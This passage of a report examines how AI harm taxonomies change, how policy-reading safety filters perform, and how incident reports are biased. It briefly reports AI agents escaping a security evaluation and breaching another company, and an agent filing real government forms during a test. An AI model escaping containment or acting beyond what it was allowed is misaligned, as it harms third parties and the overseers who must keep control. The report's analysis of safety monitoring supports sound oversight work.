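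A customer who kept logs from the first Llama Guard would need something like this rough crosswalk to compare them with newer ones:

| First Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes, or hate |
| Sexual content | Sexual content, sex-related crimes, or child sexual exploitation |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Nonviolent crimes, or indiscriminate weapons |
| Regulated substances | Nonviolent crimes |
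| Criminal planning | Violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, or several others |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |

Only the first Llama Guard's categories for regulated substances and self-harm each map to a single MLCommons category. Even for self-harm, the counts would not match exactly, because the MLCommons policy lacks the first Llama Guard's rule about links to health resources.

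Codes can also change meaning between versions. S11 meant sexual content in Llama Guard 2, but it means suicide and self-harm in Llama Guard 3 and 4. A log that records "S11" is ambiguous unless it also records the filter's version. Some of the coding systems that OHDSI imports reuse codes too, and OHDSI avoids the problem by giving each meaning its own identifier and dates.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has mostly grown without changing its categories. Its *Repository Updates* (2024) described adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025. The public can suggest frameworks, and the team publishes which ones it accepts and rejects. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced version 4, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risks.

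The incident tracker changed more. Its original ten types of harm came from the CSET framework, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* lists three additions: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to work out what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The page does not explain the additions, but the AI Incident Database (2025), which supplies the tracker's reports, had begun to follow epistemic harms more actively because convincing fakes were becoming so common.

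MIT has classified every incident in the database on the 13-type scale, including those from before the change. Of the four revisions, this one handles old data best, and a language model makes the reclassification practical. None of the four seems to have a published crosswalk from old categories to new ones, although the tracker hardly needs one if its ten original types kept their definitions.

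Relabelling everything creates a different problem if the categories, the model and the instructions all change together, because nobody can then tell which of them caused a rise or fall in the counts. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the team announced that it would reclassify all reports with a new choice of model and new instructions. It could separate the effects by running the old and new systems on the same few hundred incidents and changing one thing at a time.

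The new types may also be hard to rate. In a pilot, two experts rated the severity of ten incidents on the original ten types, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a form of kappa. Psychological and epistemic harm are both intangible, and CSET's annotators found intangible harm harder to agree on.

### How emotional dependence became a category

People complained about emotional dependence on chatbots for years before any major developer tested for it. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role play, and many users wrote online about their grief. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend, with GPT-5. After users complained, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

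These complaints were hard to count because they had no category of their own. The MLCommons list had nothing on dependence. MIT's "overreliance and unsafe use" category included emotional dependence, but it also covered people who trust an AI system too much in a medical emergency. The version of the CSET framework for the AI Incident Database left psychological harm for a later edition.

OpenAI defined "emotional reliance" in October 2025, when it described changes to how ChatGPT answers in sensitive conversations. The term covers signs that a user is exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but not ordinary warm or frequent conversation. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week.

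OpenAI then built a test from difficult conversations. Its updated model gave acceptable answers in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models and published results for GPT-5.1 the following month.

The definition is good because it has a clear boundary. A company that counted every affectionate message would produce a much larger but less meaningful number. The results are harder to interpret because OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the conversations and tested its own model. The clinicians who graded its answers to sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Another developer could report a better score just by using an easier test or a narrower definition.

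The new category also covers only part of what users had complained about. OpenAI's test examines what a chatbot writes, so it can't detect the distress users feel when a company withdraws a model or changes its personality. A user may feel that loss without having neglected anyone, and so would not meet the definition of emotional reliance. This distress needs a separate category, such as "loss of or change to an AI companion". If the taxonomy records how a harm came about, the options should include "change to the service" alongside "content" and "action".

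### A procedure for adding a category

Suppose a company has 20,000 stored complaints and suspects that it needs a category for emotional dependence. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set a threshold for evidence before counting. For example, the company might require ten reports from different users within six months, or a single report of a death or serious injury. Several news stories about the same person count once.
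2. Write a definition with examples on both sides of the boundary. A user who stops seeing friends to talk to a chatbot is included, and one who merely talks to it every day is not. The definition should also give a priority rule for complaints that mention suicide.
3. Make the category provisional. It gets a permanent identifier and a start date, and coders can use it immediately. Until the category is final, published totals also count its reports under the old categories, so the trend doesn't break.
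4. Relabel a sample of old complaints, with two people who work independently. If they often disagree, the company should revise the definition and try again with new complaints.
5. Publish a crosswalk that marks each link as exact, broader or narrower. OHDSI did this for 142,113 links between medical codes and found that 17% lost detail.
6. Add examples to the safety dataset, retrain the filter, and test it on the old categories as well as the new one. Some filters can follow a new written rule without retraining, but they still need the test. Until the filter covers the harm, its logs should record the category as "not checked".
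7. Set a review date, perhaps six months later. The company then makes the category permanent, merges it with another or closes it to new reports.

Relabelling takes the most work, because cases could be anywhere in the old data. The company might start with the 1,500 complaints labelled general distress or "other", which would take one person about 50 hours at two minutes each. It could then check a random sample of 300 from the remaining 18,500.

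Even if that sample contained no cases, as many as 185 could remain among the 18,500 complaints, possibly more than the company found in the first group. This figure comes from a common rule of thumb that, with 95% confidence, puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 1% here. A language model could search all 18,500 for likely cases, and people could then check its choices and a sample of the complaints it rejected.

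Before splitting a category, the company should also check that each part will still receive enough reports to trigger an alert. Schroll and colleagues see the same problem of too few reports per category in MedDRA's growth. If the numbers are too small, the company can record the detail at a lower level and keep counting reports at the level above.

A category that coders can't distinguish from its neighbour, or whose definition mixes two different harms, is a better candidate for retirement than one that merely has few cases. Some categories, such as biological weapons, should ideally stay empty. When the company retires a category, it should keep the old code, as MedDRA does, and never reuse it for another harm.

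### Speed, stability and a shared list

MedDRA's maintainers originally published a new version every quarter. They changed to twice a year after version 4.0, in June 2001, because users said that constant updates and recoding took too many resources. OHDSI used to publish new versions whenever its users needed them, which left its members with different versions. It now publishes on a fixed schedule, in February and August.

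A half-yearly schedule would suit AI taxonomies too, as long as editors can add provisional categories in between. A fixed schedule alone would be too slow, because new AI harms can spread within weeks as an app or model reaches millions of people. Recoding also takes less work than it did in 2001, since a language model can quickly relabel a whole incident database. People still have to check the labels and repair saved queries, and a law or contract that refers to a category may take years to amend.

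Benchmarks need more stability than incident databases do. A developer can't show that a new model is safer than the last one if the categories changed between the two tests. It makes sense to keep a benchmark's main categories fixed for a year or more and report scores for new harms separately. When the main list changes, the developer can test one model under both versions, which links the old and new scores as a comparability ratio would.

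It is less clear who should maintain the list. A company that maintains its own taxonomy can fit it to its products and change it within a day. The drawbacks are familiar from drug safety, where companies once modified the available vocabularies to suit themselves. *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* points out that custom dictionaries lack a central body to maintain them, may fall out of date and often have poor version control.

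A shared list makes reports from different companies comparable, but people may still use different categories from it. Ostropolets and colleagues examined 22 data sources that had all converted their records to OHDSI's vocabulary. Of the 742,337 concepts in the data, 36% appeared in only one source and just 95 concepts appeared in all 22. Some of this variation is legitimate because countries sell different medicines, but the sources also used several codes for a measurement as simple as body temperature. MedDRA's maintainers try to prevent this inconsistency with a guide to choosing terms, which they update with every release.

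A shared list also needs funding and authority. Companies pay for MedDRA, and major regulators require it. The MLCommons list is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is for testing chatbots, and no regulator requires companies to use it for reporting incidents. Fees based on revenue could fund a shared AI list without excluding small developers. Regulators and independent researchers would need to help decide what it contains, since the companies that pay might prefer to leave out harms that embarrass them.

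If companies keep separate lists, someone has to maintain the crosswalks between them. For two medical vocabularies, this work includes a five-year agreement, yearly releases and a separate system for change requests, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes* (2025). Ten AI companies with one list each would need 45 crosswalks to connect every pair, but only ten to connect each list to a shared one.

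The shared list could therefore be fairly short, with each company's own narrower categories below it. MedDRA's rules forbid users to change anything, which would be hard to enforce in a field that still disagrees about what counts as a harm. But a related rule for medical dictionaries, that a company altering a published list should not call it by the original name, would work well for AI.

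## Filters that read a written policy

Adding a category usually means labelling new examples and retraining the filter. A newer kind of filter receives the policy as text each time it classifies something, so a company can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy. If such filters were reliable enough, a company might not need to maintain a taxonomy.

### Learned categories and written policies

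OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a conventional filter on thousands of examples labelled under a policy. The filter infers the boundary between allowed and prohibited content from these examples, without being given the policy itself. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a decision and its reasoning. The policy can cover things that no general harm taxonomy lists, such as posts on a video game forum that discuss cheating. Developers can also start from a ready-made policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of policies for protecting teenagers.

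Llama Guard falls between the two kinds. It reads a list of categories with each conversation, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that structural changes to the list require retraining.

### A rule for a new harm

Suppose the developer of a companion app learns that its characters make users feel guilty for logging off, and writes a one-line rule: "A reply is a violation if it pressures the user to stay in the conversation." The table shows what happens as the developer adds to the rule, assuming a careful person applies it.

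| Text added | Reply to check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: running down the user's friends or family counts as pressure | The user is leaving to meet a friend, and the companion says the friend doesn't really care | Pass | Block |
| Exclusion: asking a user in danger to stay until they have help is allowed | A suicidal user wants to log off, and the companion asks them to stay while they call a crisis line | Block | Pass |
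| Exclusion: fiction that the user requested is allowed | In a role play, a ghost begs the user's character not to leave the castle | Block, on a literal reading | Pass |
| Condition: the fiction exclusion doesn't cover a character's reaction to the user really logging off | The user says goodnight, and the jealous girlfriend they designed says she will cry all night | Pass | Block |
| Borderline example: "come back soon" is allowed, but "I'll be miserable until you do" is not | The companion says it enjoyed the chat and hopes to talk tomorrow | Unclear | Pass |

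The one-line rule would have blocked the jealous girlfriend case. The exclusion for fiction accidentally allowed it, and the condition blocked it again. A developer should therefore recheck all the earlier cases after each edit, as well as the case that prompted it.

### How developers train these filters

Adding a policy to the input of an existing filter doesn't work well, because the filter has already learned to link certain content with certain labels. *SingGuard* (2026) describes how Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained a filter for text and images to break that link.

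The team began with examples labelled under a default taxonomy, then varied the policy shown with each one. The policy could be the full taxonomy, part of it, a single rule, or several rules merged and reworded. The team also changed the titles and numbering so that the filter could not rely on them.

It then added counterfactual labels, which show what the right answer would be under a different rule. A language model widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, and the team recalculated the label. For example, a photo of a glass of wine could be safe under the default rules and unsafe under a rule for a children's website. Since the photo is the same, the filter can get both labels right only by using the rule. Other models proposed new rules and checked that they made sense.

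More than a million of the roughly 3.1 million training examples also included written reasoning that went through the rules one at a time and marked each as broken, not broken or not applicable. In the last training stage, the team rewarded the filter for correct final answers, mostly for choosing correctly between safe and unsafe and partly for naming the right rule. The team excluded the filter's first word, its quick verdict, from this stage so that the reasoning could more easily overturn it.

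*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a similar method from Alibaba. A language model wrote rules that would either keep or reverse the original verdict on a text. The model then judged the text again using only the new rule, which made it harder to invent a verdict that justified a bad rule. A second model discarded inconsistent examples. The finished filter is partly conventional, because it learns its 28 built-in categories during training and needs only their names. A new category needs a full description.

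OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard's approach is based on, by rewarding it when its decisions matched those of human experts.

### The argument for dropping the taxonomy

The case for replacing a taxonomy with written policies depends on three claims:

1. People can describe a new harm in words as soon as they notice it.
2. The filter applies an unfamiliar description as reliably as a familiar one.
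3. Nothing else depends on fixed categories.

If all three were true, a company could keep one document, edit it whenever a new harm appeared, and skip the crosswalks and version numbers. OpenAI makes a more modest case, recommending gpt-oss-safeguard for emerging or changing harms and for developers with too few examples to train a conventional filter.

### Do filters apply unfamiliar rules reliably?

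Researchers have tested the second claim the most. Many report an F1 score out of 100, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are violations).

Piao and colleagues built a test from 62 pairs of images. In each pair, editing software removed the harmful part of one image, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that banned kissing. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four, because it had learned to call everything safe. This is an extreme case, since the model had no unsafe examples to learn from under that policy. But even the team's best filter averaged 49.4 across the five policies, barely above the 48.7 of the general model it was built on.

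In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 265 images and 28 policies. Almost every image was allowed under some policies and banned under others. The researchers trained their own filter on some kinds of policy and kept others out of training.

| F1 score | Policies like those in training | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 |
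| Gemini 3 Flash, a general model | 67.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 |

The trained filter nearly matched people on the policies in its training set but scored about 20 points lower on held-out policies. The held-out policies were not harder, since people did slightly better on them. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no training on either set, also did better on the held-out policies and beat the trained filter on them. Training on a set of policies can therefore produce a filter that applies those policies very well but is mediocre on new ones.

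Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *SAFEVISION*. They gave their image filter a policy and four written examples for each of eight categories missing from its training list: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. The larger version of the filter did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other specialised filters. The smaller version tended to use categories from its training list instead of the new ones. However, that list already had categories for violence, for weapons and substance abuse, and for disasters, so the filter had probably seen guns, cocaine and fire in training. Gambling and cults are therefore a fairer test of whether it can apply a new category.

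*SingGuard* used 2,000 examples to test how its filter handled both new bans and new permissions. The filter was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model of similar size. Its training helped it enforce new bans, but it still caught only 57% of the content that had been safe until a new rule banned it. The training did not help it recognise content that a policy change had made acceptable. It was right about that content 72% of the time, slightly less often than the general model.

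Changing an old rule may be harder than adding a new one. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's filter scored 91 on new rules for an online shop and 75 when the rules widened or narrowed an existing category. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 77 and 67, respectively. It missed 36% of violations of the new rules, but under the changed categories, 48% of what it flagged was acceptable. Alibaba designed both tests, but a general model, Qwen3-32B, beat Alibaba's filter on both when allowed to reason at length.

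*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest text benchmark. It has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. A model must name every rule that a conversation violates and no others. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The figure fell to 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, as in the companion example, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that were new to the model.

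Accuracy on each rule is higher than these figures suggest, because a single mistake in 20 rules counts as a complete failure. If mistakes were independent and every policy had exactly 20 rules, the three scores would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy on each rule. Errors per rule would still roughly triple between the easiest level and the hardest. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

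OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a similarly strict test and reports that the larger model labelled a text correctly under every policy supplied in 46.3% of cases. The report adds that conventional filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. *BARRED* (2026) also concludes that filters which accept any policy are somewhat less accurate than filters trained for one task.

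The second claim is therefore false for the specialised filters tested so far, although the gap may be smaller for strong general models. Policy-reading filters are still useful in the first weeks after someone notices a new harm, when there are no labelled examples and a conventional filter has no category for it. A filter that catches 57% of cases is much better than none, and the cases it finds can be used to train a more accurate one.

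### Harms that the filter cannot see

A clear rule doesn't help if the filter never receives the evidence needed to apply it. For example, a company could easily write a rule about emotional dependence that covers users who neglect their friends because of a chatbot, but each of a user's 200 conversations might look ordinary on its own. The rule on pressuring users to stay works better because a single reply can violate it.

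The company could instead apply the dependence rule to a summary of each user's conversations over several months. That would require it to keep and analyse far more personal data, and the summary might leave out the details that matter.

Agents raise a similar problem, because the harm may be in a series of actions. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests whether filters can apply written policies to records of an agent's actions, using 59,997 policy-record pairs. *UniGuard* (2026) separates filters for agents from filters for prompts and answers, because the risks can come from the agent's tools or build up over several steps.

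For the agent that filed real government forms during a test, the rule could be "never submit a form outside the practice site". To apply it, the filter needs the address of each site and a list of the practice addresses, and it has to compare them before the agent presses "submit".

The first claim is therefore true but less useful than it sounds. People can usually describe a harm once they notice it, but someone must also give the filter the right records.

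### What else needs fixed categories

The third claim is the weakest, because even the developers of policy-reading filters use taxonomies. *SingGuard* used a taxonomy of more than 80 risk types to combine public datasets that had different labels. For its benchmark, it listed 2,124 keywords in each of two languages under 78 detailed categories, then searched for more examples wherever a keyword had too few. Without the list, it would have been much harder to tell which harms were missing from the data.

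Tracking trends also requires categories that keep their meaning. When the companion app's developer exempts fiction, for instance, the number of flags falls even though the companions behave as before. Written rules therefore need version numbers and permanent identifiers as much as a taxonomy does. If a filter reports only a rule's title, any change to the title will look like the start of a new trend.

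Comparisons between developers are harder still, because a company can report fewer violations by writing a narrower rule. Researchers who compare filters have the same difficulty. *UniGuard* reduces some filters' labels to "safe" and "unsafe" to score them together, but those scores can't show which harms each filter misses. In Alibaba's general tests, gpt-oss-safeguard had to follow the labelling standards written for YuFeng-XGuard's training data, which may have favoured Alibaba's filter.

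A company that publishes safety results or shares incident data needs a taxonomy, even though a gaming forum that only wants to remove posts about cheating does not. The company would do better to keep a short, stable list of categories with detailed written rules under each one. It can then change the rules the same day a new harm appears and revise the categories on a schedule. OpenAI already combines a taxonomy with written rules in Safety Reasoner, which sorts a model's answers by a detailed taxonomy to decide how to respond.

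### Cost, delay and wording

SingGuard takes 0.43 seconds per item to give a quick verdict and 7.28 seconds to reason fully through a policy. Checking a million replies one after another would take about five days with quick verdicts and 84 days with full reasoning. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the quick verdict is uncertain, takes 0.67 seconds per item and is almost as accurate as full reasoning on changed policies (73.8% against 74.2%). General models can also be slow. In the test by Song and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash took about six seconds per image, while their own filter took 0.16 seconds.

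OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only the content they select to Safety Reasoner. It also sometimes runs the check in the background while the user continues. That may be acceptable for a chat, where the company can still step in, but it is risky for an agent that is about to delete files.

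Small classifiers learn fixed categories, so when they run first, a new harm outside those categories may never reach the filter that could recognise it. This is the problem that written policies were meant to solve. The companion app's developer would have to train a new first-stage classifier, send every reply to the slower filter, or check only a sample. Errors also add up across the two stages. If the first stage selects 90% of violations and the second catches 80% of those, 28% get through.

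Xu and colleagues found that their larger filter did better when the policy gave detailed, structured examples than when it gave only a category name. The filter did best with four examples and got worse with too many, so adding an example after every complaint may eventually make a policy less effective. The general models were much less sensitive to the number of examples.

A developer can check whether a rule's wording changes the filter's decisions by writing the same rule in three ways and running each version on 200 replies that people have already labelled. If the decisions differ on many of them, the rule is probably too vague or the filter too sensitive to phrasing. The filter's explanations are weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy supplied. A developer may be able to start using a written rule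 without labelled examples, but needs them to find out whether the rule works.

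## Which harms get reported

Companies use reports of harm, such as news stories, complaints, security tests and statements by other companies, to help decide which rules to write and which examples to collect. These reports are a small and uneven sample of the harms that occur. Drug safety researchers have compared voluntary reports with fuller records for decades and have identified several ways the reports can mislead.

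### Most harms go unreported

A spontaneous report exists only if somebody notices a harm, suspects the medicine and reports it. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

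Doctors did not reliably report serious reactions either. The median share of serious reactions that went unreported fell to 80% in general practice but stayed at 95% in hospitals. One example is toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases over six years.

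Many health workers fail to report adverse drug reactions because they don't recognise them. In a survey described in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 health workers had never reported one, and 43 of them said they would have if they had ever suspected one. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to both knowledge and attitudes.

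Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for this, because the multiplier depends heavily on the share of reactions that go unreported. If 94% go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. At 82% it stands for fewer than six, and at 98% for 50, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

No comparable estimate covers all AI harms, but the obstacles to reporting them are similar. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 80% of the remaining harms pass each step, about 26% reach the database, and if only half pass each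 step, fewer than 2% do.

Some harms get through these steps far more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user may spread on social media and force the company to respond. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, and most of those who described their methods submit stories they happen to read.

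### Publicity, spill-over and the early peak

Publicity can prompt people to report a harm they would otherwise have ignored. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of heart failure in patients taking DPP-4 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs. Warnings and prominent publications can increase such reports before anyone has established that the drug causes the harm.

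The effect can extend to similar products. After the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown also increased for other drugs of the same type.

In a third pattern, the Weber effect, reports peak during the first year or two after a drug's launch and then decline. Weber described it in 1984 for anti-inflammatory drugs. If it were universal, a decline in reports would be weak evidence that a drug had become safer.

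Cutroneo and colleagues say recent studies found that publicity matters less for detecting signals than researchers had thought, and that the Weber effect does not apply to all drugs. Their paper gives no typical size for the effects of publicity or spill-over, so an analyst has to check each case, for example by comparing reports from before and after a warning.

The timing of reports can depend on who asks for them. In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) examined 5,967 reactions to five drugs made by their employer, Chugai. Company representatives regularly visited hospitals to collect reports for the first six months, and reports peaked in that period for three of the drugs. For all five drugs, the share of serious reactions was higher afterwards, perhaps because doctors stopped mentioning minor ones once the visits ended.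 The study had no comparison drug without such visits, so it cannot prove that the visits caused the early peaks.

Publicity also affects which AI incidents get recorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian attributed a similar claim to a "study" in a headline. Coverage like this can encourage journalists to write about more cases, which contributors then add to the database.

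Publicity can also make the record more complete. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A chart by reporting date would show a sudden increase in escapes, although some of them had happened earlier, before people began looking for them.

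### Duplicates and missing exposure

A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and no method removes all the resulting duplicates. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that the FDA's database sometimes contains extreme numbers of them, which can create a false signal or hide a real one.

Duplicates can account for most of the apparent cases in AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so a report of a death and an article about the resulting lawsuit can become two incidents.

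Spontaneous reports also lack data on exposure, the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred. Matsuda and colleagues did not know how many patients took each drug, so they used the quantity shipped as a rough guide. Reports on eldecalcitol, one of the five drugs, increased just over a year after launch, mainly because regulators had lifted a two-week limit on prescriptions and doctors were prescribing far more of it.

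The table shows how each bias could affect four sources of evidence about AI, including red-team findings, which come from people who attack a system to find its faults. Most entries are inferences from how each source works.

| Bias | News-based databases | User complaints | Red-team findings | Company disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | Slow or private harms rarely make news | Users may not know that AI was involved | Testers find mainly what they look for | Companies may omit embarrassing cases |
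| Publicity | A lawsuit brings older cases to light | Complaints rise after a news story | Teams repeat a newly published attack | A scandal prompts a search of old logs |
| Spill-over | Journalists look for the same fault in rival products | Users become suspicious of similar apps | Testers try the attack on other models | Rivals publish figures on the same harm |
| Early peak | Launches attract coverage | New users are more easily surprised | Much of the testing happens before release | Safety reports often come out at launch |
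| Duplicates | Many articles cover one event | One user complains several times | One trick produces hundreds of bad answers | Several statements cover one incident |
| Missing exposure | Nobody knows how many people used the system | The company may know, but outsiders don't | The number of attempts is known, but they don't resemble normal use | A percentage may appear without a total |

These biases come on top of masking by heavily reported products, and several can affect the same count.

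### A test against mandatory records

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where news-based AI reports can be compared with a more complete record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They count 85 months of overlap, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

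The database had at most four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. This difference in size would not matter much if the two series rose and fell together, but their correlation was only 0.123, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One series therefore accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news reports, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

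Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases include "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and two kinds of "endemic", for harms that have become routine. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

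A kappa this low means almost no agreement beyond chance. This is partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California's record never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database includes Tesla crashes under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Journalists also have good reason to ignore a scraped bumper that the law requires a company to report. But anyone who uses the database to judge whether self-driving cars are becoming more dangerous still has the same problem, and few other AI harms have a mandatory record that would reveal it.

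The individual reports were more useful than the counts. The researchers read them and identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the start of service by its rival Cruise, and Cruise's exit in 2023. Their reading is weaker evidence than the statistical comparison because they probably already knew the industry's history.

The mileage records also made it possible to look for a trend in the incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

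Most harms have no measure of use comparable to mileage, so analysts use substitutes. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues measured the popularity of eight software tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google searches to adjust for publicity. The adjusted series rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. However, popularity among programmers is a poor measure of how many fakes people make.

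### Separating harm from exposure

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, harms the user in one of every 10,000, and 5% of the harmed users complain. The company receives five complaints. The next year the chatbot has three million conversations and harms the user in one of every 20,000, but publicity raises the share of harmed users who complain to 10%. The company now receives 15 complaints, three times as many, even though each conversation is half as likely to cause harm.

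Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. The analyst first writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The two trends then give one of four results:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

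If the evidence is too weak to tell, the result is "unclassifiable". The researchers reached that result for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their attempts.

The framework's main example concerns Americans who seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. It counts conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. These conversations are classified as harm in the framework, but under the definitions used here they are hazards unless the user suffers as a result.

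A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many cases each represented. It found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual cases and three described safety tests. The other three were composite entries, which cover many cases: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and a review of chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

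The estimated harm count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 count came from the OpenAI statement and the review of characters, so the width of the range reflects the model's guesses about those two documents. For example, the total would fit if they contributed between 10,000 and 110,000 cases and the other ten entries contributed between 14 and 25.

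The OpenAI statement is also a doubtful match. It gives the number of users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm because the number does not show that the chatbot answered them badly. An analyst should store composite entries separately and never add their estimated totals to a count of individual cases.

For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's data rather than these entries. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to estimated American use of all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate the share of bad answers, which was about 60% until July 2025 and had fallen to 8% by the last three months of that year.

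| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The researchers classified the result as "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per conversation fell. They gave this label a probability of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". More people still received bad answers than the year before, so the label should always appear beside the totals.

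The totals are uncertain. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the share of bad answers in ordinary ones may be much lower. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. But even if other chatbots had 40% of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall share of bad answers would still have fallen, to about 44%. This fall depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models being right.

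### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting can reduce under-reporting, but only for events above a legal threshold. The main AI laws set that threshold high or cover few companies.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Applies |
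| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
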